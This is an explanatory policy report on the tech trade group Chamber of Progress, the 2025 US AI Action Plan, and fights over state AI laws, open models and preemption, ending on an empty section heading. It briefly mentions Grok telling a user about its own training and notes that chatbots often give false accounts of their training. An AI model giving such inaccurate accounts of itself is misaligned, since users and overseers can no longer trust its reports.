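# Chamber of Progress's response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025

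## The trade group and the plan it responded to

On 23 July 2025 the Trump White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of more than 90 things it wanted federal agencies to do about artificial intelligence. Chamber of Progress, a center-left technology trade group, responded publicly. The group is funded by technology companies, many of which liked the plan. It also identifies politically with the Democrats, many of whom did not like the plan, so its response gives some idea of where the companies and the Democrats disagree.

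### Chamber of Progress

Chamber of Progress is a trade group, an organization that companies fund to argue for their shared interests in public policy. Adam Kovacevich incorporated it in Virginia in November 2020 and announced it on 29 March 2021, two months into Joe Biden's presidency, when Democrats also controlled both houses of Congress. Axios, writing that "lobbies follow power," suggested in *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021) that the timing was deliberate.

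Kovacevich started out as a Democratic aide, first as spokesman for Representative Cal Dooley of California and later with Senator Joe Lieberman. He joined Google in 2007 and rose to lead its 15-person US policy strategy and external affairs team, according to Brunswick Review's profile, *Adam Kovacevich*. He left in 2019 and ran government relations for the scooter company Lime. He has also supported several campaigns of Tom Cotton, a Republican senator and friend from Harvard, and he worked on Google's relations with conservatives after Donald Trump's first election.

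The companies that paid for the launch included Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter, Uber, DoorDash, Instacart and Zillow. By the time of the plan, the list had shifted toward AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, three months after the plan came out, *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases* (Dayen, 2025) listed the venture capital firm a16z, Airbnb, Amazon, Apple, Coinbase, Google, Intuit, Midjourney, Nvidia, Ripple and Uber as corporate partners, and Meta (the former Facebook) and Twitter as past ones. A company or two may have joined or left since July. Several of these firms had a direct stake in AI policy. Google trains models, Nvidia sells the chips, a16z invests in AI startups, and artists were suing Midjourney over its image generator. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on Dayen's list.

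The group's tax returns show revenue of $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023. The group does not disclose how much each company gives, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much it depends on any one of them.

Kovacevich explained the label "center-left" by saying that "we care about progressive goals, and we're not reflexively anti-business," PYMNTS reported in 2021. He said the group would work on income inequality, the social safety net and climate change, alongside the industry's usual concerns such as competition policy and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. In April 2021 the group supported higher corporate taxes to pay for Biden's infrastructure plan, and it also backed two Democratic voting-rights bills. It took less progressive positions on matters closer to its funders' business. It opposed a package of antitrust bills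 from House Democrats, fought efforts in California to reclassify some rideshare and delivery drivers as employees, and welcomed the vote of Amazon workers in Alabama against forming a union.

Critics on the left concluded early on that the label was a disguise. Sarah Miller, executive director of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher antitrust enforcement, called Chamber of Progress an "astroturf group", meaning a corporate campaign posing as a popular one. Jane Chung of the consumer organization Public Citizen called it a front for corporate interests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat whose legislation the group has opposed, said it was really the tech companies' Chamber of Commerce. Other Democrats were friendlier, including Representative Ami Bera of California, who welcomed the group and expected the party to work with it.

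Much of the suspicion concerns Google. Emails leaked to Politico in spring 2021 showed a Google employee asking colleagues to help the group recruit and mentioning "regular communication" with it. Dayen, whose magazine, *The American Prospect*, is progressive and critical of the large platforms, added that several staff and board members had worked with Kovacevich at Google. The group did not reply to his request for comment.

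Chamber of Progress's standing answer to questions about its independence is to point to its governance. Partner companies have no seats on its board, and in its self-description on National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress* page, the group says that they have no vote on its positions or veto over them, and that it keeps to its principles when they disagree. These rules limit the companies' formal control but do much less to reduce the group's dependence on them, since a company that dislikes its positions can stop paying. The group's corporate tax position is probably the best evidence of its independence, although Amazon's Jeff Bezos had endorsed a higher rate earlier the same month.

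On this record, Chamber of Progress is an industry group with Democratic politics, and it is most liberal on issues where its funders have little at stake. "Front group" therefore seems too strong a label, and "progressive" too generous. The politics do seem to be the group's own rather than its funders'. By Dayen's count, at least seven of its corporate partners gave money to Trump's White House ballroom project. After the November 2026 midterms, however, the group was looking to the incoming Democratic majority for more attention to consumer protection, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*.

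### How the plan came about

The plan began with Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after returning to office. The order gave his science and national security advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, according to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which helped write the plan, asked the public for comments. OSTP's notice, posted online by NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, described the plan's purpose as sustaining American AI dominance and sparing the private sector "unnecessarily burdensome requirements".

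About 10,000 responses had come in when the comment period closed in mid-March. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission to OSTP, and the wholesalers' trade association said something similar. The White House press release *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes both comments, along with praise from Amazon and from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Amazon and Nvidia were among Chamber of Progress's partners that autumn.

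The White House released the plan on 23 July, one day after its 180-day deadline. That evening Trump spoke at a Washington summit hosted by the *All-In* podcast and the Hill & Valley Forum, a group linking technology investors with politicians. Three executive orders accompanied the plan. One sped up permits for data centers, another promoted exports of American AI, and the third, Executive Order 14319, set ideological conditions on the AI that federal agencies buy.

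The plan has three parts, on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. Almost everything in it is a "recommended policy action" for an agency. It does not change any law, and much of its effect depended on how the agencies acted on it.

### State AI laws

Under the Constitution, federal law preempts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal agency can preempt state law only if Congress has authorized it to. A president cannot do so by publishing a plan, and the law firm Linklaters pointed out in *White House's AI Action Plan* that this one did not change the states' authority. Colorado, Illinois, Texas, Utah and New York City already had their own AI rules. Companies that operate nationally tend to want preemption because it replaces many sets of rules with one.

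Congress had just considered a blunter measure, a provision in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. When Congress preempts state laws, it often sets a federal standard to replace them. This provision set none, so many AI products might have been subject only to existing general law for a decade. The Senate version, championed by Republican Ted Cruz, used federal broadband money to put pressure on the states. According to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, opponents included defenders of states' rights and campaigners for children's online safety, who argued that consumers would be harmed. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

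Three weeks later, the plan returned to the idea of using federal money to influence state AI rules. *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the text as reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, states as a general principle that AI-related federal funding should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations that waste these funds". The instruction that follows is somewhat milder. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending for the president, is to work with agencies that run discretionary AI-related programs (those where the agency has some choice over who gets the money). Within existing law, these agencies should "consider a state's AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make that funding less effective.

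The plan makes an exception in the same passage, recommending that Washington leave states free to pass "prudent laws" so long as these do not hold innovation back too much. It defines neither "burdensome" nor "prudent", so a state legislator with a bill on, say, discrimination by hiring software could not have told from the text whether the bill counted as burdensome or prudent.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025) that the plan included elements of the moratorium the Senate had just rejected. Axios's *White House releases AI action plan* (2025) likewise called the funding language a nod to Cruz's attempt. Both measures work by threatening money, but the moratorium would have set a ten-year condition in statute, with broadband grants at stake, whereas the plan asks agencies to weigh a factor in programs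 they already run. The plan's wording is vague enough that a cautious agency could do nothing and an aggressive one could try quite a lot.

The plan also calls for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to evaluate whether state AI regulations interfere with its duties under the Communications Act of 1934. The plan calls only for an evaluation, but an agency that finds such a conflict may itself try to preempt the state law, without a new act of Congress. The law firm Loeb & Loeb wrote in *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the FCC could affect how far states can pass or enforce AI laws. But Congress wrote the act for telephones and radio, and an AI hiring tool or chatbot is not clearly either.

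### Open models

The developer of an open AI model publishes its weights, the numbers that the model learns in training and that determine its output, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Customers of a closed model send queries to the developer's servers and never receive a copy of the model. Openness creates a safety risk because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it, or stop them from removing its safeguards.

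The administration favored open models, mostly for commercial reasons. Startups can build on an open model without depending on a single supplier, and businesses and governments with sensitive data can run one on their own machines. Academic researchers often need a model's weights to do rigorous experiments. The White House also had a geopolitical reason, which was that open models could become global standards, and it wanted those standards to be American and "founded on American values".

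The plan's practical support for open models is more modest than its rhetoric. Agencies are to help develop a financial market for computing power, so that startups and academics can buy it without the long contracts that large cloud companies often require. They are also to widen researchers' access to computing through a national pilot program. The Commerce Department's telecommunications office is to bring interested parties together to encourage smaller businesses to adopt open models. The plan leaves the decision to release a model openly "fundamentally up to the developer".

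### Ideological neutrality in procurement

The plan's recommendations on ideological bias were likely to be the most awkward part for a Democratic-leaning group. The plan recommends that when the government buys large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it contract only with developers whose products are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". It also asks NIST, the federal standards agency, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its guidance on managing AI risks.

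Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", turned the procurement idea into a directive to agencies. It requires models to be "truth-seeking" and neutral. A truth-seeking model puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where the facts are unclear, as Belanger (2025) explained in *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*. A neutral model does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas", of which the order gives DEI as an example, and its developers should not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Contracts are to include these terms, and a vendor that breaks them may have to pay the cost of removing its system. A vendor can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing material such as the instructions it gives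 its model.

The order formally covers only what federal agencies buy. But the government is the technology industry's biggest customer, and Axios (2025) expected companies to start weighing their content decisions against the administration's whims. Few developers would want to maintain a separate model for the government. Trump told the summit that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, as Michigan Public reported in *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025). One of the order's examples of bias, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, matches a well-known problem with Google's Gemini in 2024. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to the heads of the major AI companies urging them to fight the order, which he considered unconstitutional.

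### Copyright

The plan does not mention copyright. Its one reference to intellectual property, in a passage on security, is about protecting the property of American AI companies. The omission is striking in a document about removing obstacles to AI, because authors, artists and publishers were by then suing most of the large developers for training models on their work without permission.

The plan did not address copyright, but Trump did in his speech that day. He said that an AI program could not succeed if its developers had to pay for every article and book a model learned from, and that China was not making its own developers do so. He compared training to reading, saying that a person who gains knowledge from a book does not violate copyright. He allowed that copying or plagiarizing an article was different. His remarks had no legal force and came with no instruction to the Justice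 Department or the Copyright Office. The question stayed with the courts, and by October Chamber of Progress was asking the administration to intervene there on the developers' side.

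## What Chamber of Progress said about the plan and how it was received

No July 2025 statement on the plan by Chamber of Progress has been found, either in full or quoted in the press, so it is unconfirmed whether the group issued a formal statement that week. Its views at the time on the plan's treatment of state laws and open models, the plan's omission of copyright, and the ideological-neutrality order are therefore unknown.

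Chamber of Progress's missing reaction cannot be reliably inferred from positions it took on other occasions. Technology groups disagreed that week about the neutrality order, and a lobbyist who wants something from an administration may praise a document he has doubts about, or keep quiet.

NITRD published the comments that OSTP received before the plan, but it is unclear whether Chamber of Progress sent one, so there is no known list of its requests to compare with the plan.

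If the group did issue a statement in July, it seems to have attracted little attention. *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025), compiled for the website Tech Policy Press the day after the release, includes 16 statements, three of them from technology trade groups but none from Chamber of Progress. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025), a round-up from the same day, does not quote the group either. No endorsement of a Chamber of Progress statement has turned up, nor any attack on one. These absences are weak evidence of how the group was regarded, because Iyer's collection also leaves out the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, which did comment on the plan.

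Other organizations' reactions are much better documented.

### Praise from business groups

Axios called the plan the AI industry's dream, and most of the trade groups' statements fit that description. TechNet, a network of senior technology executives, supported it "strongly". Linda Moore, who runs TechNet, was especially grateful that the administration would work with industry on best practices. She also praised the plan's measures on workforce training, infrastructure and AI diplomacy. She makes a reasonable case that AI companies need more from the government than light regulation. They also need power and trained workers, and the plan at least tries to help with both.

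NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, was more partisan. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, said that the difference between the Trump and Biden administrations was "effectively night and day". He said Biden had tried to command and control a young industry, and that the European Union's lack of a serious technology sector showed the result of that approach. Europe's technology sector is much smaller than America's, but regulation and fragmented capital markets are both possible reasons, and Hedger's statement does not distinguish between their effects.

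In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Commends White House AI Action Plan* (2025), Neil Bradley, the organization's chief policy officer, credited the plan with "fixing a regulatory landscape hobbled by conflicting state-level laws". The plan left all of those laws in force, so "fixing" is too generous. Bradley was on firmer ground with faster permits and affordable energy, where much of the work falls to federal agencies. (Despite the similar name, his organization is unrelated to Chamber of Progress.)

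The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) was less enthusiastic. In the passage Iyer quotes, its counsel Josh Landau lists parts of the plan he likes, including those on infrastructure, exports and security, but gives no opinion of the plan as a whole.

Some supporters also doubted whether the plan would last or deliver. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the plan was wise but said a future administration could easily undo many of its actions, and he wanted Congress to legislate. This is probably the most important criticism from the plan's own side, because a company deciding where to build a data center has to plan for longer than one presidency. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, said Americans would need to see tangible benefits, such as lower energy bills and better healthcare, before they supported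 the effort.

Anthropic said the plan reflected many of its own recommendations, and it wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for AI development as next steps. Axios presented this as a disagreement with the plan's looser approach to exports. Selling more American AI abroad helps most of the industry but may also help foreign competitors catch up, so the companies had less reason to agree on exports than on permits.

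### State AI laws

The venture capital firm a16z, one of Chamber of Progress's partners that autumn, gave the main business argument against state regulation. Speaking for the firm, Collin McCune told Axios that a "50-state patchwork" of AI laws could kill innovation and make it harder for startups to compete with richer incumbents. Small and large companies need roughly the same legal advice to understand a law, so the cost is a greater burden for small ones. How much this matters depends on the law, since a state can exempt small developers.

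Consumer groups replied that states were acting because Congress had not. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that without federal legislation, states had to be free to protect consumers. She also objected that the plan was vague about which laws and which federal funds were at risk. This seems to be the best objection to the funding provision, because a legislature that does not know which laws will cost it money may drop a useful bill that no agency would have penalized.

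Cody Venzke, senior policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), made a constitutional argument that the president was acting beyond any statute Congress had passed, and after the Senate had voted 99–1 against a similar idea. He added that 17 Republican governors had publicly opposed the moratorium, so resistance was not limited to Democrats. The ACLU summarized the plan as cutting off AI-related funding to states with robust protections, but this overstates the text, which asks agencies to weigh a state's rules within existing law. Venzke's legal objection would be much stronger against an agency that withheld a grant without authority from Congress.

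Other opponents condensed the plan in similar ways. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA's Statement on America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that the plan ties federal funds to a state's not having "onerous regulation" according to the FCC. This combines two separate provisions, the funding instruction and the FCC's review of state laws. Ben Winters, the federation's director of AI and privacy, also objected that the plan told the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, to question its own past cases, a complaint that does not depend on combining the two provisions.

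*Trump's 'AI Action Plan' Includes Zombie AI Moratorium* (2025), from the campaign group Demand Progress, announced that more than 140 groups had asked Trump to reject the provision. Separately, 167 children's advocacy organizations wrote to congressional leaders urging them not to backtrack on the Senate vote. More than 90 public interest organizations launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which, as MeriTalk reported, called for relief from "tech monopolies" and for policy that delivered shared prosperity. These numbers show that the opposition was well organized, but not how many people agreed with it, and some organizations may have joined more than one effort.

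Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the plan's work on biosecurity, testing models and understanding how they work internally. He thought this work would help the government see the risks of the most advanced systems. But he objected to the plan's treatment of state safeguards, arguing that the United States could not lead in AI without public trust.

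### The neutrality order

Even organizations that liked the plan criticized the ideological-neutrality order. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose hundreds of members include Google, praised many aspects of the plan but told Axios that in the order "politics are infecting the discussion around the technical aspects". Its spokesman, Peter Leroe-Muñoz, called the language ambiguous and said this helped nobody comply. This was a careful objection for a trade group, because he could make it without defending DEI or accusing the president of censorship.

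The rule was unfinished. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget had 120 days to issue guidance, and the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, was to write the contract language. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped design the order, told reporters that of the ideological biases the order targeted, "DEI is the main one".

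R Street's *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem* warned that the order raised concerns about government overreach and could undo much of the good in the plan. The criticism deserves some weight because the think tank otherwise approved of the administration's market-oriented policy and had no obvious partisan reason to complain.

Civil liberties groups thought the order threatened free speech. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation accepted that the government can choose what AI services to buy for its own use, but said it cannot use that power to punish a developer for offering other customers a model that expresses ideas the government dislikes. This objection is stronger against the plan than against the order, because the plan's test applies to *developers* and might cover everything a company sells. The order is limited to procurement and says the government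 should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) agreed about the limits on federal spending power and added that neutrality was an impossibly vague standard, which the administration could use for its own ideological ends. Samir Jain, its vice president of policy, said that the government should not act as "a Ministry of AI Truth". There was little evidence yet of how officials would use the power. The Defense Department had recently awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose content policies differ widely, but that was before the order. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) reported that experts were still asking, a week later, how agencies would carry out the order.

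Caleb Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, objected on more technical grounds. He said a capable model cannot avoid contested subjects because some ordinary questions depend on them. For example, a model that advises on future weather trends has to draw on climate science. If one side regards that science as ideological, the developer cannot supply a neutral answer.

Senator Markey accused Republicans of applying the standard to one side only. He noted that congressional Republicans had said nothing when Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user in May that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. Grok's answer is weak evidence about xAI, since chatbots often give false accounts of their own training. Markey's criticism of the Republicans is stronger, since they would surely have reacted differently if ChatGPT had said that OpenAI tried to train it to appeal to the left.

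Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, rejected the premise, saying "There is no such thing as woke AI." She distinguished instead between AI that discriminates and AI that works for people. A government that buys software to help make decisions about people needs to know whether the software treats them fairly, and it cannot learn that from a rule about the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

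### Open models and copyright

The plan's support for open models caused far less disagreement. CCIA welcomed the important role the plan gave them, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative free-market group on the White House's list of supporters, praised the plan for "embracing open-source development". Several critics also approved. CDT, which called the plan a missed opportunity and "highly unbalanced", counted support for open models among its positive elements. An organization's approval on this point is therefore very weak evidence of its opinion of the rest of the plan.

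People divided less predictably over copyright. Georgetown Law's *Trump Administration Unveils AI Action Plan* called it a "surprising snub" to the AI industry that the plan did not mention fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. "Snub" is probably too strong, since Trump took the developers' side in his speech the same day. TechNet, NetChoice and CCIA do not mention copyright in the passages that Iyer quotes.

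The clearest complaint about the plan's omission of copyright came from Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that also called the plan a handout to entrenched technology companies. In *President Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark*, the group said that Trump was "absolutely correct" about protecting the rights to read and learn, including for AI training, but regretted that the plan did not explain how. Nicholas Garcia, its senior policy counsel, thought that the real constraints on AI were training data, computing power and research talent, and that the plan did too little to address them. If he is right about data, leaving out copyright was a serious gap.

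### The center-left alternatives

Two groups politically close to Chamber of Progress responded to the plan with their own programs. Third Way, a center-left think tank, published an AI agenda for Democratic leaders on the day of the release. Its AI policy adviser, Mike Sexton, told Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, that many people thought Democrats in Congress "don't have a very good sense" of what the party wanted on AI. The timing supports this reason for publishing the agenda, since the administration had a detailed plan ready while Democrats were still deciding on their position.

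The New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist House Democrats, released its framework shortly afterwards. Axios' *Moderate Dems roll out AI strategy* reported that the framework shared the administration's emphasis on innovation, and that the coalition recognized that Democrats had lost valuable allies in Silicon Valley. The framework proposed a tax credit for employers that retrain their workers, including through hiring commitments made with community colleges. Axios also noted that Congress was preparing major cuts to technology and science agencies at the time. Moderate Democrats could therefore criticize the administration without opposing AI, since an administration that wants to lead in a technology will find it hard to justify cutting the agencies that support research on it.

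## Its position on state AI laws and open models

Chamber of Progress has a much fuller record on state AI laws than on the Action Plan. Between March 2024 and September 2025, it opposed bills in California, Colorado and New York. It argued most consistently that legislators should target harmful uses of AI rather than the technology or the companies that develop it.

It is much less clear what the group wanted Washington to do about such laws. Congress could replace state rules with federal ones, or impose a moratorium on state rules without replacing them. The administration could also use federal funding to press states to change their laws. Chamber of Progress did not ask for any of these three measures in its letters on the state bills discussed below.

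### California

In early 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models take precautions against catastrophic harm. Todd O'Boyle, who worked on technology policy for the group, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March to oppose it. In his letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) objected mainly to the "positive safety determination", a developer's conclusion before training that a model would have no hazardous capability, including any that outside experts could add later by modifying it. O'Boyle argued that this was effectively impossible because nobody can really know at that stage what a model is capable of.

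He was right about the difficulty but overstated the consequence. Under the bill, a developer that could not make the determination could still train its model with safeguards, including a way to shut it down. He also dismissed the risks as "nightmare scenarios for which there is no basis in reality", a claim that has become harder to defend. The following year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company's own tests of Claude 4 had found some concerning responses, as reported in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

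The group also warned on its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, that developers would have to certify safety under penalty of perjury, which carries up to four years in prison in California. It argued that the bill would restrain speech, in the form of code, before publication. O'Boyle signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

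Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill that required large developers to disclose how they measured and tested for catastrophic risks. Anthropic supported it, and Amodei said the company already made such disclosures. The state Senate passed it 37–0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that opposition in July, the month of the Action Plan, and again in September, after amendments that included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. TechNet, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce took the softer position of opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. Newsom signed it in September.

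The group's opposition to SB 53 is more revealing than its opposition to SB 1047. SB 53 relied mainly on disclosure and did not require developers to vouch for a model before training it, so O'Boyle's main complaint no longer applied. The committee did not record the group's reasons, and the group may have objected to the details. But it probably did not want California to regulate frontier developers, even fairly lightly.

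### Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 addressed discrimination by AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. In a letter of 10 May 2024, *SB 205*, Kouri Marshall, who handled state policy in the region for Chamber of Progress, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. He argued that it would force companies to reveal valuable business information to competitors, including what data they had trained on. In his testimony to legislators, Marshall (2024) said this would discourage smaller platforms in particular from trying new approaches.

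Marshall's better argument was that discrimination is wrong online or offline, and that a law about AI alone ignores the offline kind. He said Colorado should instead strengthen its existing laws on discrimination, fair housing and equal pay. This is a reasonable position for a group that calls itself progressive, but enforcing those laws often depends on someone suspecting discrimination, and a rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, let alone why it scored them badly. Disclosure can help with that. Marshall also did not suggest any specific amendments to these laws.

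Polis signed the bill anyway, and the group turned to changing it. Its comments to the state's AI task force, *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205*, are dated 17 December 2025, which must be a slip for 2024, since an archived copy dates from January 2025. Marshall wrote that it was difficult or impossible to define AI without also covering ordinary software. He believed civil rights law already applied to algorithms. He wanted legislators to close any loopholes sector by sector, and he asked for a delay at a minimum.

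The group got the delay at a special session in August 2025, when legislators postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 but rejected attempts to gut it, according to Simon in *Colorado's AI Act*. More than 150 lobbyists worked on the session, so it is hard to say how much difference any one group made. Complaints also came from outside industry. Phil Weiser, the state's Democratic attorney general, had told a Senate committee in May that the law had "unintended and problematic consequences". In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he recommended a delay if legislators could not fix the law before their regular session ended.

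### New York

Chamber of Progress was the first signatory of a letter of 12 May 2025 opposing New York's RAISE Act, another bill on frontier models. The seven other signatories included CCIA, NetChoice and the R Street Institute, which published the letter as *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)*. The signatories objected to annual independent audits, to fines based on a developer's spending on computing and staff, and to liability for misuse by third parties. They compared this liability to blaming a car manufacturer for every accident on the road. The comparison leaves out that carmakers must meet safety standards before selling a car and are liable for defects.

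They also complained that the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university research project, and took this as an implicit admission that the rules were unnecessary. The exemption shows at most that the legislature was lenient toward its own project.

The letter's most important argument for federal policy was that the bill would reach developers with no direct business ties to New York. This would make the state a "de facto national regulator" and might create conflicts with other states' rules or federal ones. It is the closest that Chamber of Progress came in these letters to a case for preemption. But the signatories asked New York to drop the bill, enforce existing laws against misuse and support safety research, and did not ask Congress to act.

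Governor Kathy Hochul signed a revised version in December 2025. New York's technology industry association, Tech:NYC (2025), welcomed the changes because they largely aligned the act with California's AI law and so reduced the patchwork of state rules. This was at best a partial success for Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed the California law.

### Preemption, the moratorium and funding

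It is unclear whether Chamber of Progress supported the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025. Democrats were divided on the moratorium, so the group's politics do not indicate its position. Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported it even though he had signed his state's AI law, his spokesman said in IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. After House Republican leaders reportedly revived the idea in November 2025, the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the party, argued against both moratoriums and preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*.

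The administration then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with federal policy. The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* reported. The secretary also had to set conditions for states to remain eligible for money from the main federal broadband program, and agencies were to review their discretionary grants. The order was considerably more forceful than the Action Plan, which had only recommended that agencies consider a state's rules when awarding money. But the order could not override a state law by itself, and the task force would have to persuade a court.

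In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which it lacked the authority to do itself. Its legislative framework of 20 March, as quoted in an op-ed carried by ArcaMax, calls for preempting state laws that impose "undue burdens", in favor of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Unlike the moratorium, this would replace the state rules with some federal ones, though the wording suggests there would be few.

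Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the main attempt to write such a law. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026, combined preemption with federal standards on cybersecurity and measures against catastrophic risks. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026).

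Chamber of Progress's views on the December order, the March framework and the 2026 bills are also unconfirmed, though it may well have commented on some of them. The last state AI law on which it has a documented position is SB 53, which it opposed in September 2025. Its interest in consumer protection after the November 2026 midterms could be consistent with either state or federal rules.

Other groups have been more visible. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that Matt Schruers of CCIA was leading the industry's side by late November 2026, and described preemption as a fight that technology companies had lost in the Senate and in Connecticut. By then, Congress was considering a federal "floor", which usually means a minimum standard that states may exceed, so it would not give companies the single rulebook that CCIA wanted.

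### Open models

Chamber of Progress made its case for open models mainly in the fight over SB 1047. O'Boyle wrote that public policy should foster "an abundance of frontier models - open and closed alike". He argued that because developers build applications on top of models, more competition between models should make applications cheaper and better. He thought SB 1047 would reduce that competition and entrench the largest companies because it treated new models more strictly than "derivative" ones built on existing models.

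The group objected that the bill would burden open models. On its campaign page, it said that the largest companies would escape costly compliance required of "those using open source and startup frontier models". It also quoted Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who made the more specific argument that open-source developers would take on indefinite liability for anyone who retrained their models to do harm.

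Askonas had a point, because open developers lose control of a model when they release it, which makes a rule covering later modifications much harder for them to satisfy than for a company that runs a closed model on its own servers. However, open models may need more testing before release for the same reason, and neither O'Boyle's letter nor the campaign page addresses this.

The group does not mention open models in its Colorado letters or its New York letter, although its liability argument in New York would apply to them. On this evidence, the group favors open models but argued more often about startups and the cost of compliance.

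### The case for state laws

The strongest argument against the group's position is that states are regulating AI because Congress has not. In July 2025, the Senate almost unanimously rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to a Public Citizen count in Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). These ranged from bans on deepfakes to rules for self-driving cars. The National Conference of State Legislatures called the proposal a "clear overreach" that endangered children's privacy and safety, in a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

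Opponents have since adapted this argument to bills that do contain federal rules. In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter published by Demand Progress, a coalition accepted that the draft had worthwhile provisions, including transparency from the largest developers, but said Congress could pass those on their own merits. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Alan Butler of EPIC was still debating preemption with Schruers and Utah lawmaker Doug Fiefia in early December, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

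In its state letters, Chamber of Progress seems to answer that the gap is smaller than it looks because existing law already covers much of the harm. This argument is fairly strong for discrimination, which is illegal whatever tool an employer uses. It is much weaker for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 and the RAISE Act address, because suing a developer after a catastrophe is a poor substitute for preventing one.

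The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) argues that preemption removes duplicate or conflicting accountability, and that companies would still answer to federal regulators and the courts. This argument is good when the statute includes serious federal rules, but poor for a moratorium, which would have given federal regulators no new rules to enforce.

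### Costs and conflicts

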